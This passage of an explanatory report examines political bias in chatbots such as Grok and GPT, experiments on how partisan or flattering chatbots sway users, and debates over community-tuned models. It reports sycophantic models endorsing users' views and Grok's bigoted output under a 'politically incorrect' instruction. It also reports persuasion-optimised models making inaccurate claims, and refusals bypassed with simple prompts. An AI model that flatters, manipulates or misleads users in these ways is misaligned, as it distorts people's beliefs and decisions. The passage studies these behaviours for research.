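The Brookings researchers disagree and attribute Grok's rightward shift to fine-tuning. They cite Grok's answer in July 2025 that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and said he would fix it in the morning, and the next day's version gave low birth rates instead. An overnight change looks more like an edit to the prompt, though a quick round of training could also have produced it.

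By 11 July, the new instructions had moved Grok right mainly on government and the economy, and it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. In Brookings's tests later that year, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

### One version, three verdicts

At least two other tests have included Grok 4.3, the version the Post tested. In one, a hobbyist's project reported by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, dozens of chatbots answered the Political Compass Test at least five times each. Grok 4.3 scored furthest right, in the right-libertarian quarter. The later versions 4.5 and 4.6 scored closer to the centre line, so Grok has not moved steadily to the right.

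The AI company Vetto ran simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a second model, playing the user, pressed the chatbot to take sides. Grok 4.3 met Vetto's neutrality criteria 72% of the time, the highest rate among the five models Vetto lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the most balanced model in the Post's test, had the lowest rate, at 30%.

These results don't contradict one another, because the tests measured different things. The Post measured whether a short answer gives both sides, the Political Compass measures which option a model picks when it has to choose, and Vetto measured whether a model gives way under pressure. A chatbot could lean right on a quiz and still resist a user who wants it to campaign. An earlier version, Grok 4, scored 96% for evenhandedness on a test designed by Anthropic, a rival company, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok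 and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. Anthropic's own models scored 95%.

### Picking candidates in the 2026 midterms

The most lopsided result came in October 2026, when Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten.

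The models did more than name the likely winner. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

The percentages sound more extreme than the opinions behind them need to be. Suppose a model gives every candidate a score out of 100 and always picks the higher one. If the gap between the two candidates varies from race to race in a bell curve, then:

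share of Republican picks = Φ(m / s)

Here m is the Republican's average lead, s is the standard deviation of that lead, and Φ converts the ratio m/s into a probability. In an invented example, a model that gives the Republican an average lead of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.4 picks the Republican 92% of the time. It would do the same if the lead were 20 points and the standard deviation 14. A forced choice therefore shows how consistently a model prefers one side, but very little about how strongly.

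The Post's test allowed Grok 4.3 to argue both sides, and it did so in 8 of 30 answers. Convovo's prompt didn't allow that. Convovo also asked about people and parties instead of policies, and tested a newer version of Grok that could search the web. Any of these differences could help explain why Grok looked mixed in the Post's test and solidly Republican in Convovo's.

Web search probably mattered a great deal. Grok often consulted nonpartisan sites, but a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok searched more for candidates' views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for their views on healthcare and abortion. GPT also looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes overlooked their opponents.

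Parikh then reran 30 races with search turned off. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times. He concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", whereas Grok's result depends on its search terms and sources.

The conclusion about GPT is well supported, at least for this prompt. The conclusion about Grok is less certain, because a refusal doesn't reveal a preference, and Grok may have refused because it knew too little about the candidates. Grok's searches about immigration and crime could also stem from either its weights or its instructions, and Convovo couldn't determine which. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These may have included political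 instructions, or only technical ones about using the search tool.

Truth Search cited conservative outlets and still gave left-leaning answers, whereas Grok's Republican picks disappeared when it couldn't search the web. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can answer a quiz question about abortion from its training, while its answer about an obscure congressional candidate depends on what the search returns. Grok has not always favoured Republicans in elections, either. In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media complained in *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025) that it favoured Democrats. This is an anecdote about an older version, but it suggests that a finding about Grok can go out of date within a year.

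### What ordinary users saw

OpenAI objected that Convovo's test did not reflect ChatGPT users' experience. The consumer versions of both chatbots had declined to name a candidate when Convovo asked them the same question, though Parikh said simple prompts bypassed the refusals and produced much the same picks.

Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the vote. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The team repeated the study about a week after the election, with questions such as whom the user should have voted for given a concern about childcare costs. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT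 named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those candidates were Democrats.

OpenAI was largely right about what its customers see, and Convovo was probably right about the model's underlying preference. The app usually declines to answer, but the preference appears when it does answer. Grok's app also declined Convovo's question, so the 92% figure does not describe what its ordinary users saw either. The Princeton studies did not cover Grok or Arya. A similar audit of those two would be the best evidence of whether their customers get the politics they wanted.

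### Why a company can miss a target that a $300 experiment hit

The choice of test explains only part of the contrast between RightWingGPT and Arya. Rozado first judged RightWingGPT by political orientation tests, and Arya also came out conservative on that kind of test. But the later RightWingGPT also leaned right when it wrote policy recommendations, while the short essays Arya wrote for the Post mostly did not.

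A company may start with a model that already leans left, as most conversational models do. Without xAI's editorial instructions, Grok's answers resembled those of its competitors, which is good evidence that the instructions were counteracting the model's own tendencies. For Arya this is only a guess, because neither test shows how the underlying model behaves without Gab's changes. An inherited lean also can't be the full explanation, since Rozado's fine-tuning reversed one for about $109.

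A popular but poorly supported explanation for chatbots' similar politics is that some are trained on other chatbots' answers. Rozado suggested this for chatbots in general, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests it for Grok, but neither presents direct evidence. Models trained separately on the same web pages could also end up with similar politics, and distinguishing between these explanations would require access to the companies' training data.

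Weak or clumsy prompts are the best-supported explanation, at least for Grok. The Times analysis shows that instructions moved Grok's economic answers but left many of its social answers on the left. It also shows how hard it is to write instructions that produce only the intended change. The phrase "politically incorrect" covers both ordinary conservative opinions and open bigotry, and Grok produced both when told to be politically incorrect. A person given the same instruction would probably understand that it doesn't include praising Hitler.

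Finally, Rozado's model had to do only one thing, but a commercial chatbot also has to write code, summarise documents and get facts right, so its developers train it on large amounts of material for those purposes. Neutral material can dilute a political slant, as it did in Graham and colleagues' economics experiment. Training the slant in more strongly can damage a model's reasoning, as may have happened to the right-tuned Mistral. Arya's scrambled quiz answers might be a mild case of the same damage, though nobody has compared Arya with the model it came from.

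Training a model to be accurate may itself move it to the left. In a 2024 study cited by the LessWrong post, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, solely to prefer truthful statements. These models tended to lean modestly left. If so, a company that wants a chatbot to be both reliable and conservative might find that the two goals conflict. The post also suggests that training a model to avoid racist abuse makes it less likely to express mainstream conservative opinions, because the two often appear together online. This hypothesis has not been tested, but it would help explain why xAI found it so difficult to make Grok less "woke" without also making it offensive.

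## Do partisan chatbots change their users' political views?

In his warning about RightWingGPT, Rozado claims both that a partisan chatbot changes its users' opinions and that a market full of such chatbots pushes people's views further apart. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If everyone used the same conservative chatbot and moved two points to the right, public opinion would shift, but Democrats and Republicans would be as far apart as before.

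Experiments support the first claim fairly well, although the shifts in users' views mostly fade within months. The evidence on the second claim is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Slanted answers and 299 voters

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of the first claim. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without warning them that it might be slanted.

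All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Rozado fine-tuned for the later RightWingGPT. Fisher and colleagues gave the model a slant by adding hidden text to each user message, including instructions on specific topics, rather than by fine-tuning it. On the Political Compass Test, the two partisan versions leaned as intended, while the neutral one refused to take a stance on 76% of the statements. A model fine-tuned to one side might argue differently from these prompted ones.

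In the first task, participants asked the chatbot about two obscure topics. One was a cause that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The other was a liberal cause, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after. The researchers then estimated, separately for each party:

log odds of moving right by at least y points = αᵧ + β₁L + β₂C

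Here L is 1 for people who used the liberal chatbot, C is 1 for people who used the conservative one, and both are 0 for people who used the neutral one. The table gives β₁ and β₂. A positive number means the people who used that partisan chatbot moved further right than those who used the neutral one.

| Participants | Chatbot | Conservative topic | Liberal topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | 0.01 (not significant) |
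| Democrats | Conservative | +0.98 | +1.44 |
| Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Conservative | +0.19 (not significant) | +1.42 |

A coefficient of 0.98 multiplies the odds by e^0.98, or about 2.7, so a Democrat who discussed a conservative cause with the conservative chatbot had 2.7 times the odds of a given rightward move as a Democrat who used the neutral one. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, probably because the neutral one already moved participants from both parties left.

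In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They sent a draft budget to the chatbot, discussed its feedback and then made a final decision. The conversations averaged about five messages. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

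Those figures compare each person's budget before and after talking to a chatbot, and the neutral chatbot changed budgets too. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the opposing chatbot significantly changed only two of the four budget lines for participants in each party, while the like-minded chatbot significantly changed all four. People who talked to a like-minded chatbot therefore ended up with more partisan budgets than people who talked to a neutral one.

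About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Knowing about AI may have made people slightly harder to sway. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were swayed less on conservative topics, but the budget task gave only weak evidence of the same effect. People rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may differ in other ways, so these results only weakly support the idea that AI education would protect users.

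### What training adds to persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training makes a chatbot more persuasive than instructions alone. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between them and a control group.

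The team fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The fine-tuning added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also raised the share of true claims by 4.9 percentage points.

Another method worked better. The team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a hobbyist to run, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

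This training was for persuasion in general and covered positions on both sides, so it doesn't show how training on magazine articles affected the persuasiveness of Rozado's RightWingGPT. The comparison models, which lacked this training, were also instructed to persuade. Ideological training could matter mainly because it makes a chatbot argue for one side without being asked.

Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to concentrate on information raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims rated true compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though, since a large Llama model became no more persuasive when the team told it to make things up.

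Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They report that AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, an improvement too small to rule out chance.

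The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. This makes the misinformation that reporters got from RightWingGPT more worrying, because users might not have noticed it.

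### How long the effects last, and for whom

Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the comparison with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

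An average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small, and it doesn't mean that 1.9% of people would change their vote. But someone who uses a partisan chatbot regularly would keep renewing the effect. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation's effect shrinks to 40% of its size every month, and the effects add up. The total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. It isn't known whether repeated conversations add up like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the question as a priority for research.

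Paid participants are an imperfect substitute for ordinary users. The researchers assigned the topic, and participants had a reason to keep going that ordinary users lack. Fisher's participants had to send at least three messages, and conversations in the 2026 study had a median length of 14 minutes. Few people may want to discuss housing policy with a chatbot for that long. However, participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. Effects that last for months are also hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers.

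Unlike these participants, customers of a partisan chatbot would know its politics and probably share them. They may trust it more as a result, but those who already agree with it have less room to move in its direction.

### The echo-chamber argument

In his 2023 brief, Rozado argues that a chatbot with an obvious political bias will attract users who want their beliefs confirmed and drive away people who disagree, many of whom will find one closer to their own views. He expects this sorting to increase polarisation. His argument holds only if people choose chatbots that match their politics, using those chatbots strengthens their views, and the two sides move further apart as a result. The brief presents no data on users for any of these steps.

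A simple model shows how much depends on the details. Take two political camps of equal size:

change in the gap between the camps = 2u × [qc − (1 − q)d]

Here u is the share of people who use a partisan chatbot, and q is the share of those users who pick one from their own side. A like-minded chatbot moves its user c points away from the other side, and an opposing one moves its user d points towards the other side.

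If opposing chatbots have larger effects than like-minded ones, the gap between the two sides grows only when enough users choose a chatbot on their own side. If the effect of an opposing chatbot is three times as large, for example, more than 75% of users must do so. There is some reason to expect opposing chatbots to have larger effects. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole.

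The number of users matters just as much. Suppose that 2% of people use partisan chatbots, 90% of them choose their own side, c is 2 points and d is 6. The gap would grow by only 0.05 points. (All these values are invented.)

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. That figure includes people who use it for any subject, so it doesn't measure how many ask about politics, let alone how many do so on a product like Arya.

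### Do people choose chatbots that agree with them?

People seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint, reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and endorse their opinions, over chatbots that challenged them. They also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who use a partisan chatbot that shares their views may not think they are in an echo chamber.

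People also prefer flattering answers on subjects other than politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated flattering answers about personal conflicts roughly 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones.

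Users' preference for chatbots that agree with them seems to have a limit, though. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already somewhat sycophantic chatbot with a version instructed to agree even more. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were, if anything, less willing to use it again. This is compatible with the earlier result, since people may dislike both a chatbot that contradicts them and one that only flatters them. If so, a company would gain little by making its product ever more one-sided.

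Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots already shift their answers towards a user's stated ideology. Echo chambers may therefore form even without Rozado's market of rival chatbots for people to choose from. If so, labelling products by their politics would do little to prevent them.

### Does agreement make views more extreme?

In the sycophancy preprint, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The one-sided choice of facts caused the change in attitudes, and the flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This finding fits RightWingGPT quite well, because a partisan chatbot can easily present one-sided facts without flattering anyone.

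Ordinary chatbots don't have the same effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the preprint's standard models did not change attitudes. In their own experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

The researchers measured polarisation as the difference between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet it reduced this difference by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced it by less but left people no further apart than those who had no chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart in these tasks.

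This is probably because a biased set of arguments can still include some that the user hadn't considered. Suppose a person knows five arguments for her view and none against it, and a chatbot gives her the same five plus three against. Most of the arguments support her view, but all the new ones oppose it. People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer, which suggests that they were learning something.

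Most of the 30 tasks had little to do with party politics, where people may hold their views more firmly. The chatbot was also nonpartisan. The three opposing arguments probably brought people closer together, and a partisan chatbot could leave them out, so the result is better evidence about ChatGPT than about Arya.

### Are groups moving apart?

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from outside the laboratory in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They analysed millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Like Rozado (2025), they judged political slant by comparing vocabulary with that of speeches in Congress.

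After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move an author from the middle of their own side into its most extreme 30%. The comments also became less toxic on average, by about the difference between a typical comment and one in the least toxic fifth.

Wang and colleagues link the polarisation to AI because it was concentrated among occasional commenters, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI assistance, such as longer comments and more predictable wording. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the politics of the post they answered. This softened disagreement when people replied to the other side, but it also strengthened agreement within each side, and the second effect was larger.

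The study has important limits as evidence for Rozado's argument. It concerns a general chatbot, and the researchers inferred from writing style who was using it. It also measures what people posted, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who pastes an AI-written reply can sound more partisan without having changed their mind. AI assistance could also have affected the measurement directly, if polished prose contains more of the phrases politicians use. The researchers' checks make the 2022 midterm elections an unlikely cause, but an observational study can't rule out every other change on the forum.

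### Conversations that narrow the gap

Rozado also suggests in his brief that AI could reduce polarisation by showing people a range of legitimate views, an idea he later pursued with DepolarizingGPT. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach, using chatbots that broke political stereotypes. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a version of GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the person's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with their opinion.

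The researchers measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The baseline for comparison was a chatbot that shared both the person's party and opinion, as in a small-scale echo chamber. Compared with people who talked to that chatbot, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among those who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, and 3.1 points smaller among those who talked to one from their own party that disagreed.

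The opposing-party chatbot that agreed with participants worked mainly by making them warmer towards the other party, while the own-party chatbot that disagreed with them made them cooler towards their own. Participants' positions on the issue hardly moved, so a chatbot can apparently change how people feel about their opponents without changing their politics. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the like-minded chatbot making people more partisan. Nearly all the effects had disappeared in a follow-up at least four weeks later.

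AI can also weaken false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with a follow-up at two months. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. Operators can use a chatbot's ability to produce relevant claims quickly for either purpose, so the effect depends heavily on what they tell it to argue.

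A chatbot that narrows political divides may have trouble attracting users. Kim's participants were less satisfied with the conversations that challenged their expectations, even though the discussion was as good or better. In the sycophancy experiments, too, people avoided the chatbots that made their views less extreme.

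## Should a chatbot be tuned to one political group?

People like chatbots that agree with them, and a hobbyist can now make one for a few dollars, so most groups that want one will be able to get it. Whether that is good depends on the group. A chatbot that argues for lower taxes raises fewer problems than one that gives false medical advice, so the second is a better test of any general rule. Suppose an online community of parents who believe vaccines cause autism asks a developer to fine-tune a chatbot on its posts.

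### The case for

General-purpose models represent many groups' opinions badly. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers told the models to answer as members of a particular group. People over 65 and widowed people were among the worst represented.

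Those models are now old, but Graham and colleagues' more recent comparison of GPT-4.1 with Democrats and Republicans does not cover the elderly or the widowed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question of whose values models reflect as unaddressed, and warns against a "Silicon Valley default".

This is a good argument for representing groups accurately, which RightWingGPT did not try to do. A chatbot that always gives the conservative answer misrepresents the many conservatives who disagree with that answer. A market in partisan chatbots would also do little for widowed people, because they don't have a party of their own.

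Another argument is that a single default gives its maker influence over everyone who uses it, and very few people can end up shaping that default. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" in *Personalisation within bounds*. In one OpenAI project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the feedback data, and in an Anthropic project about 20 workers supplied 80%. Rival chatbots could divide this influence among more people, but only if they don't all depend on the same few companies. GIPPR, for example, depended on OpenAI.

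Finally, an openly partisan chatbot may be more honest than one that falsely claims to be neutral. Readers of a conservative magazine know its slant, and a label would give a chatbot's users the same information. But the label would protect them less than one might hope. In the experiment with 299 American voters, people who noticed their chatbot's slant were swayed about as much as those who didn't.

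### The case against

Users choose a partisan chatbot, but it may harm other people. GPT-4chan produced racist and antisemitic abuse because it imitated its community well. The Gradient reports that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who had criticised the model's release, received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. Nobody has suggested that his bots wrote them, but a model tuned to a hostile forum would make such messages easier to produce. In the vaccine example, the people harmed include a baby who is too young for the measles vaccine and catches the disease from an unvaccinated child.

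Cheap tuning also helps propagandists as much as it helps churches or trade unions. However, a propagandist can train a model in private or simply write a prompt, so a ban on public community chatbots would mostly restrict people who are open about what they are doing.

Tuning may also make a chatbot less accurate, though how much seems to depend on the training data. The closest evidence to the vaccine case is Graham and colleagues' food-safety experiment, in which a model became more accepting of false health beliefs even when it was trained on accurate answers written in the style of a wellness magazine. A developer who gave the parents correct information in their own style might therefore still end up with a chatbot that agrees with them too readily.

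### Neutral on values, accurate on facts

Rozado proposed in his 2023 brief that AI systems should state what the evidence has established and stay neutral on most questions that evidence can't settle, such as abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty. One of his examples of an established fact is that vaccines do not cause autism.

Under this rule, the developer should refuse to train the chatbot to claim that they do. The chatbot could still explain the parents' objections to compulsory vaccination, as long as it also explained the other side. It would present the parents' political view fairly, but it probably wouldn't be the chatbot they asked for.

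Many questions mix facts and values, however. Suppose a mother asks whether to vaccinate her daughter, and the mother's reasoning follows this rule:

vaccinate if p₁ × h₁ > w × p₂ × h₂

Here p₁ is the chance that an unvaccinated child becomes seriously ill, p₂ is the chance of a serious reaction to the vaccine, and h₁ and h₂ measure how bad each outcome would be. The weight w is how much more she minds harm that results from her decision to act. If the two outcomes are equally bad, p₁ is 1 in 1,000 and p₂ is 1 in 100,000 (invented figures), she should vaccinate unless w is above 100. Medical research can estimate both probabilities but can't determine what w should be. A chatbot following Rozado's rule would state the probabilities firmly and let her choose w.

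That rule works when researchers agree on the facts. It works less well when they disagree, as they do about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. Someone then has to decide when the evidence is conclusive, and that person has much of the power the rule was supposed to take away. A chatbot can also mislead while staying accurate, for example by describing every rare side effect of the measles vaccine at length and mentioning the disease only once.

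The rule is still useful because many claims, such as the supposed link with autism, are clearly on one side of the line.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to serve people who disagree.

An **Overton pluralistic** model gives every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.) The definition separates correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. For a question x and a model M:

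W(x) = all reasonable answers to x, and M is Overton pluralistic if M(x) = W(x)

Both sides of the debate over compulsory vaccination would qualify as reasonable. The autism claim is harder to classify because the evidence is against it, but if one person in ten believed it, those people might count as a significant swath. To exclude the claim, a developer has to put evidence ahead of popularity. Sorensen and colleagues also allow other restrictions, such as safety rules, and suggest that a model could show how much support each answer has.

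A **steerable** model faithfully reflects whatever perspective it is asked to take. The parents' chatbot would meet this definition by telling them that vaccines cause autism. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the problem and say that developers may want to rule out some perspectives, such as hate speech. Whether the parents get their chatbot therefore depends on which perspectives developers exclude.

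It is also hard to show that a model represents a group faithfully. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answers when asked to speak for a group and still misrepresent it. Santurkar's steered models did roughly this.

A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population G does:

P(y | x, model) ≈ P(y | x, G)

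If G is the whole country and 10% of people believe in the autism link (an invented figure), about one user in ten would get a false answer. If G is the parents' community, nearly every user would. This makes a distributional model a poor source of advice, though it could help a health department anticipate the parents' objections before designing a campaign. The target is also uncertain. If 40% of 200 surveyed members gave a particular answer, the true share could easily be anywhere from 33% to 47%, so we can't tell from the survey whether a model that gives that answer 35% of the time is wrong.

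A community model may be more useful as part of a larger system than as a chatbot on its own. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model draws on several community-specific models and another model merges their answers. In a system like this, a model tuned on the parents' posts could supply their concerns without giving anyone medical advice directly. The 2026 project instead trains one small model to present the range of views by itself.

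### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and her colleagues at Oxford start from the individual user rather than the group. In Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, they describe a personalised model as one that predicts each word from the preceding text and also from who the user is:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Here wₜ is the next word and Uᵢ is user i. They compare a chatbot tuned to one user to a bespoke suit, and one tuned to a whole community to a suit off the rack. Many of the benefits and risks are the same. Both can respect values that a general default ignores, but they can also reinforce a user's biases, contribute to polarisation or stereotype people.

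A 2023 paper proposes three tiers of control. National or international rules set limits that nobody can change. Within those limits, the company providing the model adds its own restrictions or requirements. Users can then adjust whatever the rules and the company leave open.

In a country where it is legal to say that vaccines cause autism, the first tier would not stop the parents' chatbot from saying it, so the outcome would depend on the company. A strict company could let the parents choose the chatbot's tone and have it discuss side effects in detail, but forbid the false claim. The parents could then switch to a company that allows everything. The three tiers specify who makes each decision and in what order, but not what the company should decide.

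### Approximating neutrality

Rozado's rule assumes that a chatbot can be neutral on values. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that it can't, because a moderate view is still a political position and declining to take a side tends to favour whichever side is stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality, they argue, depends on values such as tolerance. They add that no one can fully check whether a system is neutral, because its makers' intentions are hidden and the consequences of its answers are uncertain.

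They conclude that developers should aim to get closer to neutrality and be open about the trade-offs. They list eight ways to do this, which give very different results for the parents' chatbot.

| Technique | How it works | Result for the parents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | No use to them |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead | A vaccination schedule, perhaps |
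| Reasonable pluralism | It gives all reasonable views | Both sides on compulsory vaccination, but no autism claim |
| Output transparency | It labels slanted answers | The false claim, with a warning |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and topics alike | The same answers as everyone else |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's views | The chatbot they asked for |
| System transparency | Its maker publishes its slant | The chatbot they asked for, with a label |
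| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently slanted systems compete | The chatbot they asked for, as one of many |

Four of the eight would let the chatbot make the false claim, and Fisher and colleagues mark all four as weak on safety.

The nearest thing to a general defence of partisan chatbots is neutrality through diversity, which treats AI as a marketplace of ideas where each product may be biased but users can compare several. Its formal condition is that the variance of the systems' answers must exceed some threshold, but variance is a poor measure of a healthy market. In an invented example, two chatbots at −8 and 8 on a political scale have a variance of 64, while four at −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a variance of only 5, although the four moderate ones would probably serve users better. The defence also requires people to know each system's bias and consult more than one system. The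 evidence that people prefer chatbots which agree with them makes it doubtful that they would consult several.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how models respond to questions about 17 American conspiracy theories. They considered a balanced answer appropriate for good-faith questions, such as a request for the arguments on each side, and a refusal appropriate for bad-faith ones, such as "How much longer can they keep [it] a secret?" GPT-4o gave balanced answers to 82.4% of the good-faith questions, according to its own labels. Across the whole study, human checkers agreed with its labels 75% of the time.

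The distinction would be hard to apply to the parents. Many of them would ask the second kind of question sincerely, and they might see a refusal as part of the cover-up. A short correction with the evidence would probably do more good.

None of these positions is a complete answer, but Rozado's distinction between facts and values can be combined with Fisher's transparency. A developer could let a group have an openly labelled chatbot that argues for its values, as long as the chatbot doesn't make clearly false factual claims or abuse outsiders. RightWingGPT would meet this standard with a label and some corrections on climate change. GPT-4chan would not, and neither would the parents' chatbot unless they gave up the autism claim.

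### Who could enforce a limit?

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service have the most control, because the tuned model usually stays on their servers and they can switch it off. Data that passes moderation can still shift a model's politics, so screening the training files is not enough. A provider could test the finished model instead. Graham and colleagues' 40 messages from users with dangerous health beliefs or plans would probably expose the parents' chatbot and would cost very little to run.

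A site that hosts models can restrict downloads, but it has to do so before release. By the time Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, copies were already circulating.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have even less control. They can forbid certain uses in a licence, as Yotsuba's makers did, but they can't see what someone does with a copy on a private computer. They could refuse to publish the weights, but that would also shut out researchers and harmless communities.

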